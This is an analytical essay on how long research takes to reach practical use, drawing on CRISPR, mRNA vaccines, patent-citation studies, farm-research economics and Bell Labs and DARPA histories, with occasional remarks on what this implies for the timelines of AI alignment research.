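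The first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR took less than half as long, although almost everything about it was new. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could direct a bacterial protein to cut DNA at a place they chose. British regulators approved the treatment for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder in November 2023. Its effect was so large that a small trial could detect it, whereas a drug that prevents one heart attack for every hundred patients needs a far bigger trial. Of the 29 sickle-cell patients whom doctors had followed for long enough, 28 went at least a year without a severe attack of pain.

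The lag is 36 years if counted from 1987, when Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan reported strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA without knowing their function. Their paper would be a good candidate for Comroe and Dripps's category of essential work with no clinical aim.

The messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19 are the usual example of a discovery reaching patients quickly. They carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise.

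| Starting event | First authorisation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids: randomized trial (1972) | British guidance, 1995* | 23 years |
| CRISPR: repeated sequences reported (1987) | November 2023 | 36 years |
| CRISPR: programmable cutting (2012) | November 2023 | 11 years |
| RNA vaccine: mice make protein from injected RNA (1990) | December 2020 | 30 years |
| RNA vaccine: modified RNA that provokes less inflammation (2005) | December 2020 | 15 years |
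| RNA vaccine: genetic sequence of the virus (January 2020) | December 2020 | 11 months |

*The drug was already on sale, so the date is that of the guidance on using it before birth.

The 11 months were possible because Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and others had already spent decades on the method. Companies also overlapped the phases of their trials, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The pandemic shortened the last trials, since a vaccine trial can produce a result as soon as enough participants have caught the disease. In the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, 170 people had caught it by November, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

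Anyone hoping for an equally quick payoff in alignment would have to name a method that already nearly works and lacks only its final target. Without such a method, the 15-year or 30-year lag is the fairer comparison.

Gene editing may now be reaching the same position. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare and often fatal liver disorder, using an editor designed for his mutation. They had made and tested it in about six months. American regulators had allowed the treatment for him alone, and there was no comparison group, so the six months don't include the large trials that take up most of an ordinary drug's development.

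## Measuring lags through patents that cite scientific papers

The forward cohort contained only 101 medical findings, because somebody had to look up what became of each one. Patents let economists study millions of papers at once, because a patent lists earlier work, which sometimes includes scientific papers. For each paper cited, a computer can calculate the lag between the year the paper appeared and the year the inventor applied for the patent.

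### The distance between a paper and a patent

Many papers influence technology only through other papers. To capture these indirect links, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, joined 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers into one network of citations. They gave each document a distance, D, from the boundary between science and technology:

- A paper has D = 1 if a patent cites it. Otherwise its D is one more than the lowest D among the papers that cite it.
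- A patent has D = 1 if it cites a paper. Otherwise its D is one more than the lowest D among the patents it cites.

A document with no path across the boundary has no D, and counts as unconnected. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 1990, and three later documents build on it:

| Document | Year | Cites | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 1990 | | 3 |
| Paper turning the theorem into an algorithm | 1995 | Theorem | 2 |
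| Paper using the algorithm to sharpen medical images | 1999 | Algorithm paper | 1 |
| Patent on a scanner | 2004 | Imaging paper | 1 |

The theorem is three citations from the patent, and its lag is 14 years. If another company cited the theorem directly in a patent application in 2015, its D would fall to 1, but the lag along that path would be 25 years. D is the smallest number of citations linking two documents, and the path with the fewest citations may not be the quickest or the one through which the inventors learned of the idea. For example, the scanner's designers might have learned the theorem at university and never read the imaging paper.

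Ahmadpoor and Jones found that citations connected 79.7 per cent of papers with at least one citation to a later patent, and 60.5 per cent of patents to an earlier paper. The average delay was 6.66 years when a patent cited a paper directly (D = 1). At six citation links (D = 6), it was about 20 years for papers and 23 for patents. The five extra links added about 13 years to the delay for papers, or less than three years per link. In Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), Jones said that discoveries were "paying off in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

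These results don't mean that a paper has an 80 per cent chance of paying off within 20 years. The papers dated from 1945 to 2013 and the patents from 1976 to 2015, so some papers had 70 years to become connected to a patent and others had two. The 80 per cent also leaves out papers that nobody cited.

Papers can also easily acquire distant connections to patents. *Mapping the Links Between Science and Technology With Citations and Semantics* (Liu, Amdaoud and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Patent Office, found that only 10 per cent of the connected papers were at D = 1 (cited directly by a patent). That is about 8 per cent of all papers with a citation (0.10 × 0.797). If ten later papers cite a given paper, and each has an 8 per cent chance of being cited directly by a patent, the chance that at least one of them is cited is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent. If ten more papers cite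 each of those ten, a patent almost certainly cites at least one of the hundred. Citations cluster within fields, so the true chances are lower, but most papers with a fair number of successors would end up connected to some patent even if their influence had faded to nothing along the way.

Direct citations give a more useful figure. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) searched American patents for citations to every article published since 1984 in 244 prominent journals. The articles published in 2000 form a forward cohort, and nearly 16 per cent of them had at least one patent citation by 2018, which gives F(18) for a first patent citation. A patent citation is a much easier endpoint to reach than a licence for use in patients, which 5 per cent of the medical findings obtained.

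### From a patent to a payoff

A patent application is usually closer to a proof of concept than to a first use. *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (Ke, Teng and Min, 2021) quotes a finding by Jensen and Thursby that most university inventions are "little more than a 'proof of concept'" when a company licenses them. Philips filed its patent on gallium nitride for lighting more than 30 years before bright blue LEDs went on sale.

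CRISPR shows that the lag to a patent can be a poor guide to the lag to a payoff. Its discoverers applied for patents at about the time they published their method, but the first treatment took another 11 years. An earlier group had applied for a CRISPR patent in 2008, but the American patent office rejected the application because nobody yet understood the mechanism well enough to make it work.

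For software, patent data may instead make the lag look too long. Liu and colleagues note that inventors sometimes disclose an invention in a paper instead of a patent, either because the law doesn't allow a patent or for strategic reasons. An AI company may never apply for a patent on a new training method, so patent data would miss the payoff even if it came within months. Patent data also miss what researchers learn in one job and use in the next, such as which experiments are likely to fail.

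### Why patents cite papers

Scientists cite papers to show what their work draws on, but the citations on the front page of an American patent serve a different purpose. Anyone involved in the application has a legal duty to disclose earlier work that might show the invention isn't new or is obvious, even if they found that work years after finishing the invention. They don't have to list the tools that helped them build it, or the research that helped them avoid a dead end.

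Patents also cite papers in the body of the text, where the inventor has to explain the invention well enough for another specialist to reproduce it. In an example from Bryan and colleagues, the inventor of a cancer drug writes that the team injected mice using a technique from an earlier paper. The citation replaces a page of instructions, and it is good evidence that the team used the paper.

The two lists overlap little. Bryan and colleagues found that only 24 per cent of front-page citations also appeared in the text, and only 31 per cent of in-text citations also appeared on the front page. To test which list better recorded what inventors had used, they examined biotechnology patents whose inventors had also published the same research as a journal article. References from the article appeared 68 to 138 per cent more often in the patent's text than on its front page.

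Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen (2013) checked citations against a survey in which managers of industrial laboratories reported how much they relied on public research. Citations to papers matched the managers' answers better than citations to other patents did. One likely reason is that patent examiners add nearly half of the front-page citations to patents but only about 5 per cent of those to papers. Bryan and colleagues later used the same survey and found that citations in the patent's text also rose with a laboratory's stated reliance on public science.

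These tests support using citations to compare groups of patents, but any single citation is weak evidence. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, a preliminary draft by Arts and Melluso, brings together surveys that asked inventors what they had used. Between 30 and 65 per cent of patents whose inventors had relied on research cited no papers. Inventors also judged roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the papers their patents cited unimportant to the invention. The draft also reports Roach and Cohen's estimate that citations capture only about half of what science contributes to companies' innovation.

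Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi have filled part of the gap with a public dataset that covers citations on the front page and in the text of American and European patents. They found that 32.3 per cent of patents cite at least one scientific work. About 26 per cent do so on the front page and 13.4 per cent in the text. Liu and colleagues report that when Marx and Fuegi added the in-text citations to Ahmadpoor and Jones's network, the share of documents at D = 1 rose to 29 per cent. Some of the distance in the original network therefore came from counting only front-page citations.

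### How missing citations affect the lag

Unimportant citations would have little effect on the average lag if the papers they cite were about as old as the important ones. Missing citations are a bigger problem, because they make the average lag look shorter than it was. Arts and Melluso assembled cases with strong evidence that an inventor knew a particular paper, for example because the inventor had helped to write it. Only 26 to 56 per cent of the patents cited the paper, depending on the kind of evidence, and they were more likely to cite it if it was recent.

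Arts and Melluso tried to recover the missing links from the wording of patents. They found the first scientific paper to use each of millions of phrases, such as "monoclonal antibody", and then searched for those phrases in the full text of 7.7 million American patents. Only 22 per cent of the patents cited a paper in their data, but 96 per cent contained at least one phrase that had first appeared in a paper. The results depend heavily on which kind of link one dates:

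| What the patent takes from science | How the lag runs | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| A paper it cites directly (Ahmadpoor and Jones) | Publication to application | 6.66 years |
| A paper it cites (Arts and Melluso) | Publication to application | 10 years |
| A phrase that first appeared in a paper (Arts and Melluso) | First paper to application | 46 years |

The 46-year average reflects how much old science modern technology still contains. It is a poor guide to the time before an idea's first use, which is what a forecaster needs and could be far shorter. For example, "epidermal growth factor" first appeared in a 1967 paper, and more than 23,000 patents have used the phrase since. An inventor who used it in a 2017 patent application would add a 50-year lag to the average, even though other inventors had been working with the substance for decades.

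The same data also undermine the assumption that papers come first, since 43 per cent of the phrases that appear in both papers and patents appeared first in a patent. For example, the company Immunex introduced the phrase "interleukin-7", the name of an immune-system protein, in a 1988 patent application, and nearly a thousand scientific papers later used it. A method based only on the papers a patent cites can't record technology's influence on science, such as the steam engine's influence on Carnot.

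The gap between 6.66 and 10 years is harder to explain. The two studies cover different periods and different sets of papers, and Ke and colleagues, who studied 3.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2009, found a recent trend towards citing older science. Lags may be growing, or inventors and their lawyers may find old papers more easily now that they can search online. Ke and colleagues measured each paper's age up to the year the patent was granted, not the year of application, so their figures include the time the patent spent under examination and aren't directly comparable with those of the other two studies.

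Ke and colleagues also found that patents citing newer papers tended to have more influence on later inventions, especially if they also cited some older papers. Inventions that use research quickly may therefore also be more important, which would be encouraging for anyone facing a deadline. But the study compared existing patents, so it doesn't show that a company would get the same benefit by rushing an unready result into a patent.

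### Differences between fields

Patents directly cited 42 per cent of the connected papers in computer science, more than four times the share across all fields. Mathematics was the farthest from technology, with an average D of 4.97. Patents on nanotechnology, biomaterials and computing were among the most likely to cite papers, while patents on locks and envelopes were among the least likely.

AI papers belong to computer science, so 6.66 years is probably too long for the typical AI result that somebody patents. However, Ahmadpoor and Jones's data end in 2015, before language models became commercial products. One later example is the generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other to produce realistic images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and Arts and Melluso list it among the scientific phrases reused most in patents. Their patent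 data end in June 2023, so the lag to its first patent was at most nine years. They chose it because it had succeeded, and ordinary AI papers may take longer to reach a patent or never reach one.

Liu and colleagues question whether science and technology can be separated in AI. They ask whether the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is science or technology. If the published result is already the invention, the lag to a patent is close to zero, and any delay before it changes practice comes later, in testing and adoption.

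They also found that discoveries reach inventions in their own domain faster than inventions in other domains. They studied specialised fields that depend heavily on science, including quantum cryptography, CRISPR, and the engineering of immune cells to attack cancer. They did not study AI, but the pattern is plausible there too. A researcher who finds a better way to detect dishonest answers from a language model is writing for people who build such models, whereas someone who proves a theorem in logic or decision theory needs another person to notice that it bears on AI and translate it. This evidence suggests that lags will be shorter for alignment experiments on trained models than for agent foundations, although the study gives no basis for estimating the difference in years.

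Liu and colleagues add that a discovery's effect on inventions is spread over time, and that a domain's founding discoveries influence inventions for many years. Averaging the lags of all the patents that cite a paper can therefore overstate the wait for the first one. If patents cite a paper 2, 6, 10 and 14 years after it appears, the average lag is 8 years, but someone had already built on it after 2 years.

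## Lags in economic studies of the returns to research

Economists who study the returns to research compare what a country, industry or company spent on research with how productive it later became, and estimate the delay between the two. Patent citations show only that an inventor built on a paper, not whether the invention made anyone more productive. The spending that economists count also includes failed projects, which is an advantage over histories of famous successes.

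### The stock of knowledge

Productivity here means output per unit of all inputs combined. A farm's inputs include land, labour, machinery and fertilizer, and if its harvest grows while they stay the same, something else has improved. Most studies assume that productivity depends on a stock of knowledge built up by past research. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, write the usual model as two equations:

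productivityₜ = β₀ × Kₜ^β₁

Kₜ = w₀Rₜ + w₁Rₜ₋₁ + w₂Rₜ₋₂ + …

- **Rₜ** is research spending in year t, adjusted for inflation.
- **wₙ** is the weight given to spending from n years earlier. Together the weights form the lag distribution, and economists often scale them to add up to 1.
- **Kₜ** is the knowledge stock in year t, the weighted sum of past spending.
- **β₁** is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when the knowledge stock grows by 1 per cent.
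- **β₀** is a constant that sets the overall level.

If all the weight were on n = 10, this year's knowledge stock would equal spending ten years ago. In general, a dollar spent today adds w₁₀ dollars to the stock ten years from now.

The estimated rate of return on research depends heavily on the lag. A dollar that brings in $10 after 5 years has earned 58 per cent a year, while one that takes 25 years has earned less than 10 per cent.

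### A 24-year peak in farming

The most thorough search for a lag distribution comes from American agriculture, where the records are unusually long. Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, used farm productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002, and public spending from 1890 onwards on farm research and on extension, the services that teach farmers new methods. They assumed that the weights followed a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can rise to a peak and then fall. Before scaling, the weight on spending from k years ago is

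(k − g + 1)ᵃ × λᵏ⁻ᵍ, where a = δ/(1 − δ)

The gestation lag, g, is the initial period in which research has no effect, so the weights up to that point are zero. Alston and colleagues also set them to zero beyond 50 years. Two numbers between 0 and 1, δ and λ, control the shape. The first factor grows with k and the second shrinks, and the weights peak where the second starts to shrink proportionally faster than the first grows.

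The best fit had δ = 0.90, λ = 0.70 and g = 0, which makes a equal to 9 and the weight (k + 1)⁹ × 0.7ᵏ. The weight is multiplied by (25/24)⁹ × 0.7, or 1.011, from year 23 to year 24, and by (26/25)⁹ × 0.7, or 0.996, from year 24 to year 25. Research therefore has its largest effect 24 years after the spending. Although g is zero, the first ten years carry only about 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so there is a gestation lag in practice.

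Alston and colleagues found these values by running the regression for each of the 64 combinations of eight settings of δ and eight of λ. They decided against a finer search because the best models were nearly indistinguishable. They fixed g at zero from the start and allowed lags of up to 50 years partly because they were inclined to permit long lags.

The estimated peak also depends on the form of the equation. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) report in *Research Lags Revisited* that the peak moved from year 24 to year 13 when the model used the plain values of productivity and knowledge instead of their logarithms. The logarithmic version fitted better, so year 24 is the better estimate.

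### The convention in industry

Economists who study companies usually assume a very different pattern. Each year's research joins the knowledge stock at once, or after a short delay of g years, and the stock then loses a fixed share, d, of its value every year:

Kₜ = (1 − d) × Kₜ₋₁ + Rₜ₋g

The newest research to enter the stock therefore counts most. Alston and Pardey cite a review of 1,464 estimates of the return to industrial research. Of these, 64.4 per cent used a decay rate of exactly 15 per cent, and 88.2 per cent allowed no gestation lag. The two sets of weights spread the effect of a year's spending very differently:

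| Years counted from the spending | Share of total effect: 15% decay, no gestation | Share of total effect: gamma weights for farming |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 56% | under 0.1% |
| First 10 | 80% | 0.5% |
| First 20 | 96% | 20% |
| First 30 | 99% | 65% |

The evidence for a 15 per cent decay rate is thin. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan describe a 2007 survey of five industry studies whose estimates ran from −11 to 52 per cent. A negative rate would mean that knowledge gains value with age. The survey's author concluded that 15 per cent was consistent with the evidence, but so is almost any other rate in that range.

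Fast decay is somewhat plausible, at least for a single company. Companies spend far more on development than on basic research, so their work starts closer to a product. A company can also lose its advantage from an invention when a rival improves on it, even if the underlying knowledge stays useful to everyone else. But neither point explains how research could raise output in the year somebody pays for it. Zvi Griliches, who did much to found this field, wrote in 1992 that such timing "is just not possible".

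### Slow magic

In *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) argue that research takes many years to affect productivity and then keeps affecting it for a long time. They think many economists get this timing wrong. The best support for their view comes from the histories of particular crops, which don't depend on a regression.

Alston, Pardey and Ruttan estimate that breeding a new wheat variety takes 5 to 10 years, and that its benefits peak 15 to 25 years after the work begins. Farmers need time to learn whether a variety suits their soil and climate. Its influence can continue after they stop planting it, because breeders use old varieties as parents for new ones. Pioneer 2375, a wheat released in 1989, has 133 documented entries in its family tree, and 31 of them date from before 1920.

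Hybrid corn was slower. In 1918 Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, proposed a practical way to produce it, and farmers in Iowa began to adopt it in the early 1930s. Commercial planting became significant at least 20 years after the scientific work began, and adoption was complete after about 40 years.

Part of this delay was the wait between harvests. Norman Borlaug, breeding wheat in Mexico, shortened the wait by growing two generations a year, one on the irrigated north-western coast and one on the high plateau around Toluca. This cut the time to develop a variety from about ten years to about five, but it didn't directly shorten the time farmers then took to adopt one.

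### Why the data can't settle the shape

*R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) tests rival lag distributions on long-run data for American agriculture. Wang and colleagues reject both the industrial convention and the model common in studies of economic growth, in which research raises productivity immediately and permanently. They prefer a gamma distribution with a maximum lag of 50 years, and estimate an elasticity of 0.21 and a benefit of $18 for each extra dollar of research. The elasticity estimate is sensitive to details, since a working version of the paper put it at 0.28.

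They reject the rival models partly on statistical tests and partly on what economists already know about how farm research works. In an earlier version of the comparison, which Alston and Pardey describe, the growth model failed badly because it implied that more knowledge made farms less productive. The other models, including one with geometric decay, gave surprisingly similar elasticities and returns, even though the timing of the benefits differed. Alston and Pardey say that prior knowledge was decisive in choosing among them.

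The underlying difficulty is that research spending tends to grow smoothly. Suppose it grows at exactly the same rate, γ, every year. Spending n years ago was then Rₜ/(1 + γ)ⁿ, and the knowledge stock is

Kₜ = Rₜ × [w₀ + w₁/(1 + γ) + w₂/(1 + γ)² + …]

Everything inside the brackets is constant, so the stock grows at the rate γ whatever the weights are, and changing the weights only changes β₀. A lag of 2 years and a lag of 40 would therefore fit the productivity record equally well. This is a case of multicollinearity, in which the possible causes move together too closely for a regression to separate them.

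Actual spending doesn't grow quite so steadily, and all the information about the lag comes from changes in its growth rate. For example, growth in American farm research spending slowed in the mid-1970s. If nothing else affected productivity, an economist could estimate the lag by seeing when productivity growth slowed too. But companies and foreign governments were also doing farm research, and Alston and colleagues didn't have long enough records of either to include them. Having data from 48 states helps, because spending rose and fell at different times in different states.

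In 1979 Griliches advised economists to choose the shape of the lag from prior knowledge and accept "a moderation of our demands on the data". Most have followed his advice. The people who decided which curves to try knew the histories of wheat and corn, so the 24-year peak is not fully independent of those histories as evidence for long lags.

### Sudden changes in government budgets

One way round the problem is to look for abrupt changes in spending that were unrelated to the state of the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens did this in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), using appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises agencies to spend. They collected every appropriation for research and development from 1947 to 2019 at five large agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science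 Foundation. Then they read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each of the 257 significant changes had happened.

Congress made 46 of those changes in response to short-run economic conditions, as when it gave the National Institutes of Health extra money in the 2009 stimulus. Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded these because a recession might itself affect later productivity. Most of the other changes had aims such as reaching the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer. For each quarter up to 15 years after a change, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated how much productivity differed from what it would otherwise have been, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, research and the stock market.

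After an increase in non-defence research, business productivity did not change significantly for several years. The gains became clear after about 8 years and were still there at 15. An increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research capital by 1 per cent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent. The estimates stop at 15 years, so they are compatible with a peak at 24 years but don't confirm one.

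The eight years also include some delay before agencies spent the money. Because they spent it gradually, the government's stock of research capital didn't peak until 8 to 10 years after the appropriation. A lag counted from the day a laboratory received its grant would be shorter.

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 per cent, down from 150 to 300 per cent in the first version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*. A rough calculation gives a figure in the current range. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.11 for government research capital, after removing the effect of roads, schools and other infrastructure that states built at the same time. Government research capital averaged 6.6 per cent of GDP, and 0.11/0.066 is about 1.67, so an extra dollar of it would add about $1.67 to output each year.

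Alston and colleagues argue that even a 50 per cent return on farm research is impossible. If the $4 billion the United States spent on it in 2005 grew at that rate for 35 years, it would come to more than 100 times the country's projected GDP. They estimate a return of 9 or 10 per cent a year. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 140 to 210 per cent, which is the yearly output from research capital already in place, so it doesn't compound and leaves out the years before research pays off.

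Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign of a lasting productivity gain from defence research within 15 years. Secrecy may keep military results from other users, and more of the money goes to developing and improving particular products. The benefits might also take longer than 15 years to appear. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations. They don't show that defence research has no civilian benefit, and business productivity is a poor measure of whether a weapon works.

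This design deals with the smooth growth of spending better than the farm studies do, but it has few separate episodes to learn from. Its 74-year record contains fewer than five non-overlapping 15-year periods, and NASA received the largest part of the extra non-defence money. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that inference over such long horizons is difficult and that their confidence bands may be too narrow. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, they nevertheless use their findings to forecast that American productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 per cent higher after seven years or more if Congress fully funded the research increases in the CHIPS and Science Act.

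### Seven years, or thirty

Edwin Mansfield found a much shorter lag when he surveyed 76 large American firms for *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991). He asked about products and processes that would have been substantially delayed without recent academic research. On average, about seven years passed between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction. Mansfield counted research as recent only if it was less than 15 years old, so older research could not lengthen his average.

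In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), James Adams measured the stock of knowledge by counting academic papers instead of research spending, and compared it with productivity in manufacturing. He found a lag of about 20 years between the science and its effect on productivity when an industry absorbed the science directly, and about 30 years when it came through other industries.

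| Study | Starts at | Ends at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Academic finding | First commercial introduction | About 7 years |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Congress appropriates money | Clear rise in business productivity | About 8 years, with gains lasting to at least 15 |
| Adams | Academic papers | Effect on an industry's productivity | About 20 years, or 30 through other industries |
| Alston and colleagues | Spending on farm research and extension | Largest effect on farm productivity | 24 years |

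Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure the lag to different endpoints. Mansfield stopped at a product's first sale, when hardly anyone had it, whereas an industry's productivity changes noticeably only after many firms have adopted a method. The 24-year lag in farming therefore includes the long time it took many separate farms to adopt new methods. The studies also covered different kinds of research. Mansfield's companies named findings that had led to particular products, while Adams counted whole fields of science, including much research that was far from any practical use.

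If only a few developers need to adopt an alignment method, most of the adoption lag seen in farming would not apply, and the point at which Mansfield stopped measuring the lag is a closer match. However, his seven-year figure covers only research that companies did use, so it doesn't show how likely a new project is to succeed.

The farm weights measure how much of the total benefit arrives in each year, not how many projects have paid off by then, so they don't give a distribution of waiting times either. Suppose a few farmers plant a new wheat in year 8 and most plant it by year 24. The research has paid off in year 8, but nearly all its weight comes later. The curve would also look the same whether every project had contributed equally or one in a hundred had produced the whole benefit. The 20 per cent of the effect that arrives in the first 20 years is therefore not an estimate of F(20),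 the share of results in use by then, which could be far higher or lower.

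## Discovery to use at Bell Labs, DARPA and in computing research

The economic studies average over thousands of projects, so they can't show whether some organisations put research to use faster than others. Two American organisations have a reputation for doing so. Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) did research for the telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, earlier ARPA) pays universities and companies to work on problems that matter to the armed forces. Research at both was eventually supposed to serve a practical mission. If such a mission shortens the lag between research and use, alignment research might pay off sooner than the averages for other sciences suggest, since much of it takes place in companies that also deploy AI systems.

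### The transistor

Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, used laboratory records, letters and conversations with scientists to reconstruct how Bell Labs invented the transistor, a small solid device that amplifies electrical signals as a vacuum tube does. A transistor is made from a semiconductor, such as germanium, in which both electrons, which are negative, and "holes", which behave like positive charges, can carry a current. One kind of charge usually outnumbers the other, and the transistor depends on the scarcer kind. In 1931 the physicist A. H. Wilson published a theory that contained most of what researchers needed to recognize this, but for 16 years almost everyone in the field ignored the scarcer charges.

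Bell Labs began its semiconductor project in 1946, within a solid-state physics group that had 20 to 30 scientists and cost about half a million dollars a year. Probably fewer than half of the scientists worked on semiconductors. William Shockley, one of the group's two leaders, wanted to build an amplifier, although the early reports gave the project's purpose as understanding semiconductors. His first design, which used an external electric field to control the current, produced roughly a thousandth of the effect he had calculated. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface caused the shortfall. While testing this idea in late 1947, he and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that the device amplified. It worked on a different principle from Shockley's design. The explanation drew attention to the scarcer of the two kinds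 of charge carrier in a semiconductor, and Shockley then designed a better transistor before anyone had built one like it. Bell Labs had a reliable version by 1951.

The proof of concept came less than two years after the project started, but 16 years after Wilson's theory. The project moved quickly partly because its timing was good. Through wartime radar work at Bell Labs and Purdue University, researchers had learned to make very pure crystals and add impurities in exact amounts, and many scientists already expected a breakthrough.

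The first transistors were handmade, and a slammed door could change how they behaved. Bell Labs set up a separate development group early in 1948, within months of the discovery. By 1950 more people were working on development than on research, and Bell Labs eventually spent more on development too. A transistor hearing aid went on sale at the end of 1952. When Nelson was writing, about a decade later, vacuum tubes still brought in roughly twice as much revenue as transistors.

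### Six technologies compared

Shockley's theory also underlies the silicon solar cell, which Bell Labs demonstrated in 1954. Four years later the cells powered a radio on the Vanguard 1 satellite, where there were few alternatives and price hardly mattered. On the ground they had to compete with power stations, and solar power still supplied less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2014.

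Cellular telephony divides a city into small areas, or cells, so that distant cells can use the same radio frequencies for different calls. Bell Labs engineers proposed it in 1947, but AT&T did not start a trial with customers until 1978, in Chicago. The network needed electronics that could pass a moving caller from one cell to the next. It also needed frequencies that only the Federal Communications Commission could release, so AT&T had to wait for them even though it owned the laboratory, the factory and the telephone network.

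DARPA's best-known project is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It used packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks that travel separately. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) dates packet switching to work at the RAND Corporation in 1961, the ARPANET's first deployment to 1969 and the first commercial backbone (the main lines of the network) to 1990. Most Americans could not get online at home until about 2000.

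In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how edges scatter radio waves. It contributed a good deal to the development of stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. DARPA took up the problem in 1974, a test aircraft flew in 1977, and the F-117 entered service in 1983. It therefore took nine years to get from DARPA's first involvement to an aircraft in service.

The driverless car was also an old idea when DARPA took it up. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks remembers a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. DARPA held races for such cars in 2004, 2005 and 2007, and Brooks thinks the last, the Urban Challenge, made people take the idea seriously. Waymo, a Google offshoot, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Brooks reports that it is now licensed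 for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

| Technology | Research event | Proof of concept | First use | Wide use | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor (Bell Labs) | 1931 | 1947 | 1952 | After 1960 | Discovery to proof of concept: 16 years |
| Solar cell (Bell Labs) | 1949 | 1954 | 1958 | After 2014 | First use to wide use: over 56 years |
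| Cellular telephony (Bell Labs) | 1947 | 1978 | 1983 | Early 2000s | Discovery to proof of concept: 31 years |
| ARPANET (DARPA) | 1961 | 1969 | 1990 | About 2000 | Proof of concept to first use: 21 years |
| Stealth aircraft (DARPA) | 1962 | 1977 | 1983 | No separate stage, with one customer | Discovery to proof of concept: 15 years |
| Driverless cars (DARPA) | Before 1987 | 1987 | 2020 | Not yet | Proof of concept to first use: 33 years |

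No one stage was always the slowest. The time from proof of concept to first use is more useful to compare. It was 4 to 6 years for the transistor, the solar cell, cellular telephony and stealth aircraft, but 21 years for the ARPANET and 33 for driverless cars. The four faster technologies each had a buyer waiting with money and a definite need, while there was no such buyer for a public computer network in 1969 or a robot taxi in 1987.

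Six cases are too few to prove the pattern, and some of the dates are debatable. AT&T's Chicago trial was nearly a finished service, so counting it as the proof of concept makes the next stage look short. The 21-year figure for the ARPANET depends on not counting researchers as users, although they used the network for their own work from the start.

### How a mission might shorten the lag

Nelson thought Shockley's wish for an amplifier was important to the result. He argued that if someone with no interest in amplifiers had produced the same theory, it would probably have taken some time for another person to notice what it was good for. The physicists at Purdue are the closest thing to a comparison group. Nelson believed their work might have led to the transistor, and the idea of a semiconductor amplifier was common at the time, but Bell Labs invented it first. Bell Labs also had an exceptional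 staff, so the comparison doesn't show how much the interest in devices contributed. If Nelson was right, how long agent foundations research takes to be put to use will depend partly on whether the theorists, or their readers, are trying to build something.

Bell Labs mostly let its scientists choose their own problems. It kept them close to the telephone business by hiring in relevant fields and putting researchers and development engineers in the same building. But it discouraged researchers from working on a device beyond a simple model. A development group took over from there, so the arrangement depended on that group being ready.

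Having research, development and manufacture in one organisation doesn't guarantee quick results. Xerox's laboratory in California invented Ethernet, a way of connecting nearby computers, in 1974, and the start-up 3Com released its first product seven years later. IBM began work in 1975 on processors that use a small set of simple instructions. ARPA then paid for two university projects inspired by IBM's design. The Stanford project began in 1981, and its leaders helped to found a company that released a commercial chip in 1985.

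The Stanford project had no factory, but it could send its designs to a shared service that made small batches of chips for researchers supported by ARPA. This gave a university one of the main advantages of an industrial laboratory, the ability to build and test its designs. The project's leaders then took the results to the new company themselves. The National Academies describe training students as the most common way for research to reach industry, which suggests that results can move quickly between organisations if people move with them.

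Shockley's group worked for about two years without pressure to produce anything practical, which probably helped. But patience often just keeps slow research alive, so a patient funder can have a longer average lag between discovery and use than an impatient one, even if it never delays anything. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) lists speech recognition among its examples of what long-term government funding can achieve. Researchers began that work in the early 1970s, and it led to a successful program for continuous speech on personal computers in 1997. Methods for shading three-dimensional images date from the 1960s and reached consumer products in the 1990s. An impatient funder would have cancelled such projects and been left only with successes that had short lags.

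DARPA's programme managers usually come from universities or companies and stay for a few years. The National Academies attribute part of the success of American computing to recruiting managers from the research community and letting them take risks. According to the 2003 report, successful managers defined projects broadly and changed them in response to early results. Such changes could well save time, because the transistor group at Bell Labs also succeeded by abandoning its original design.

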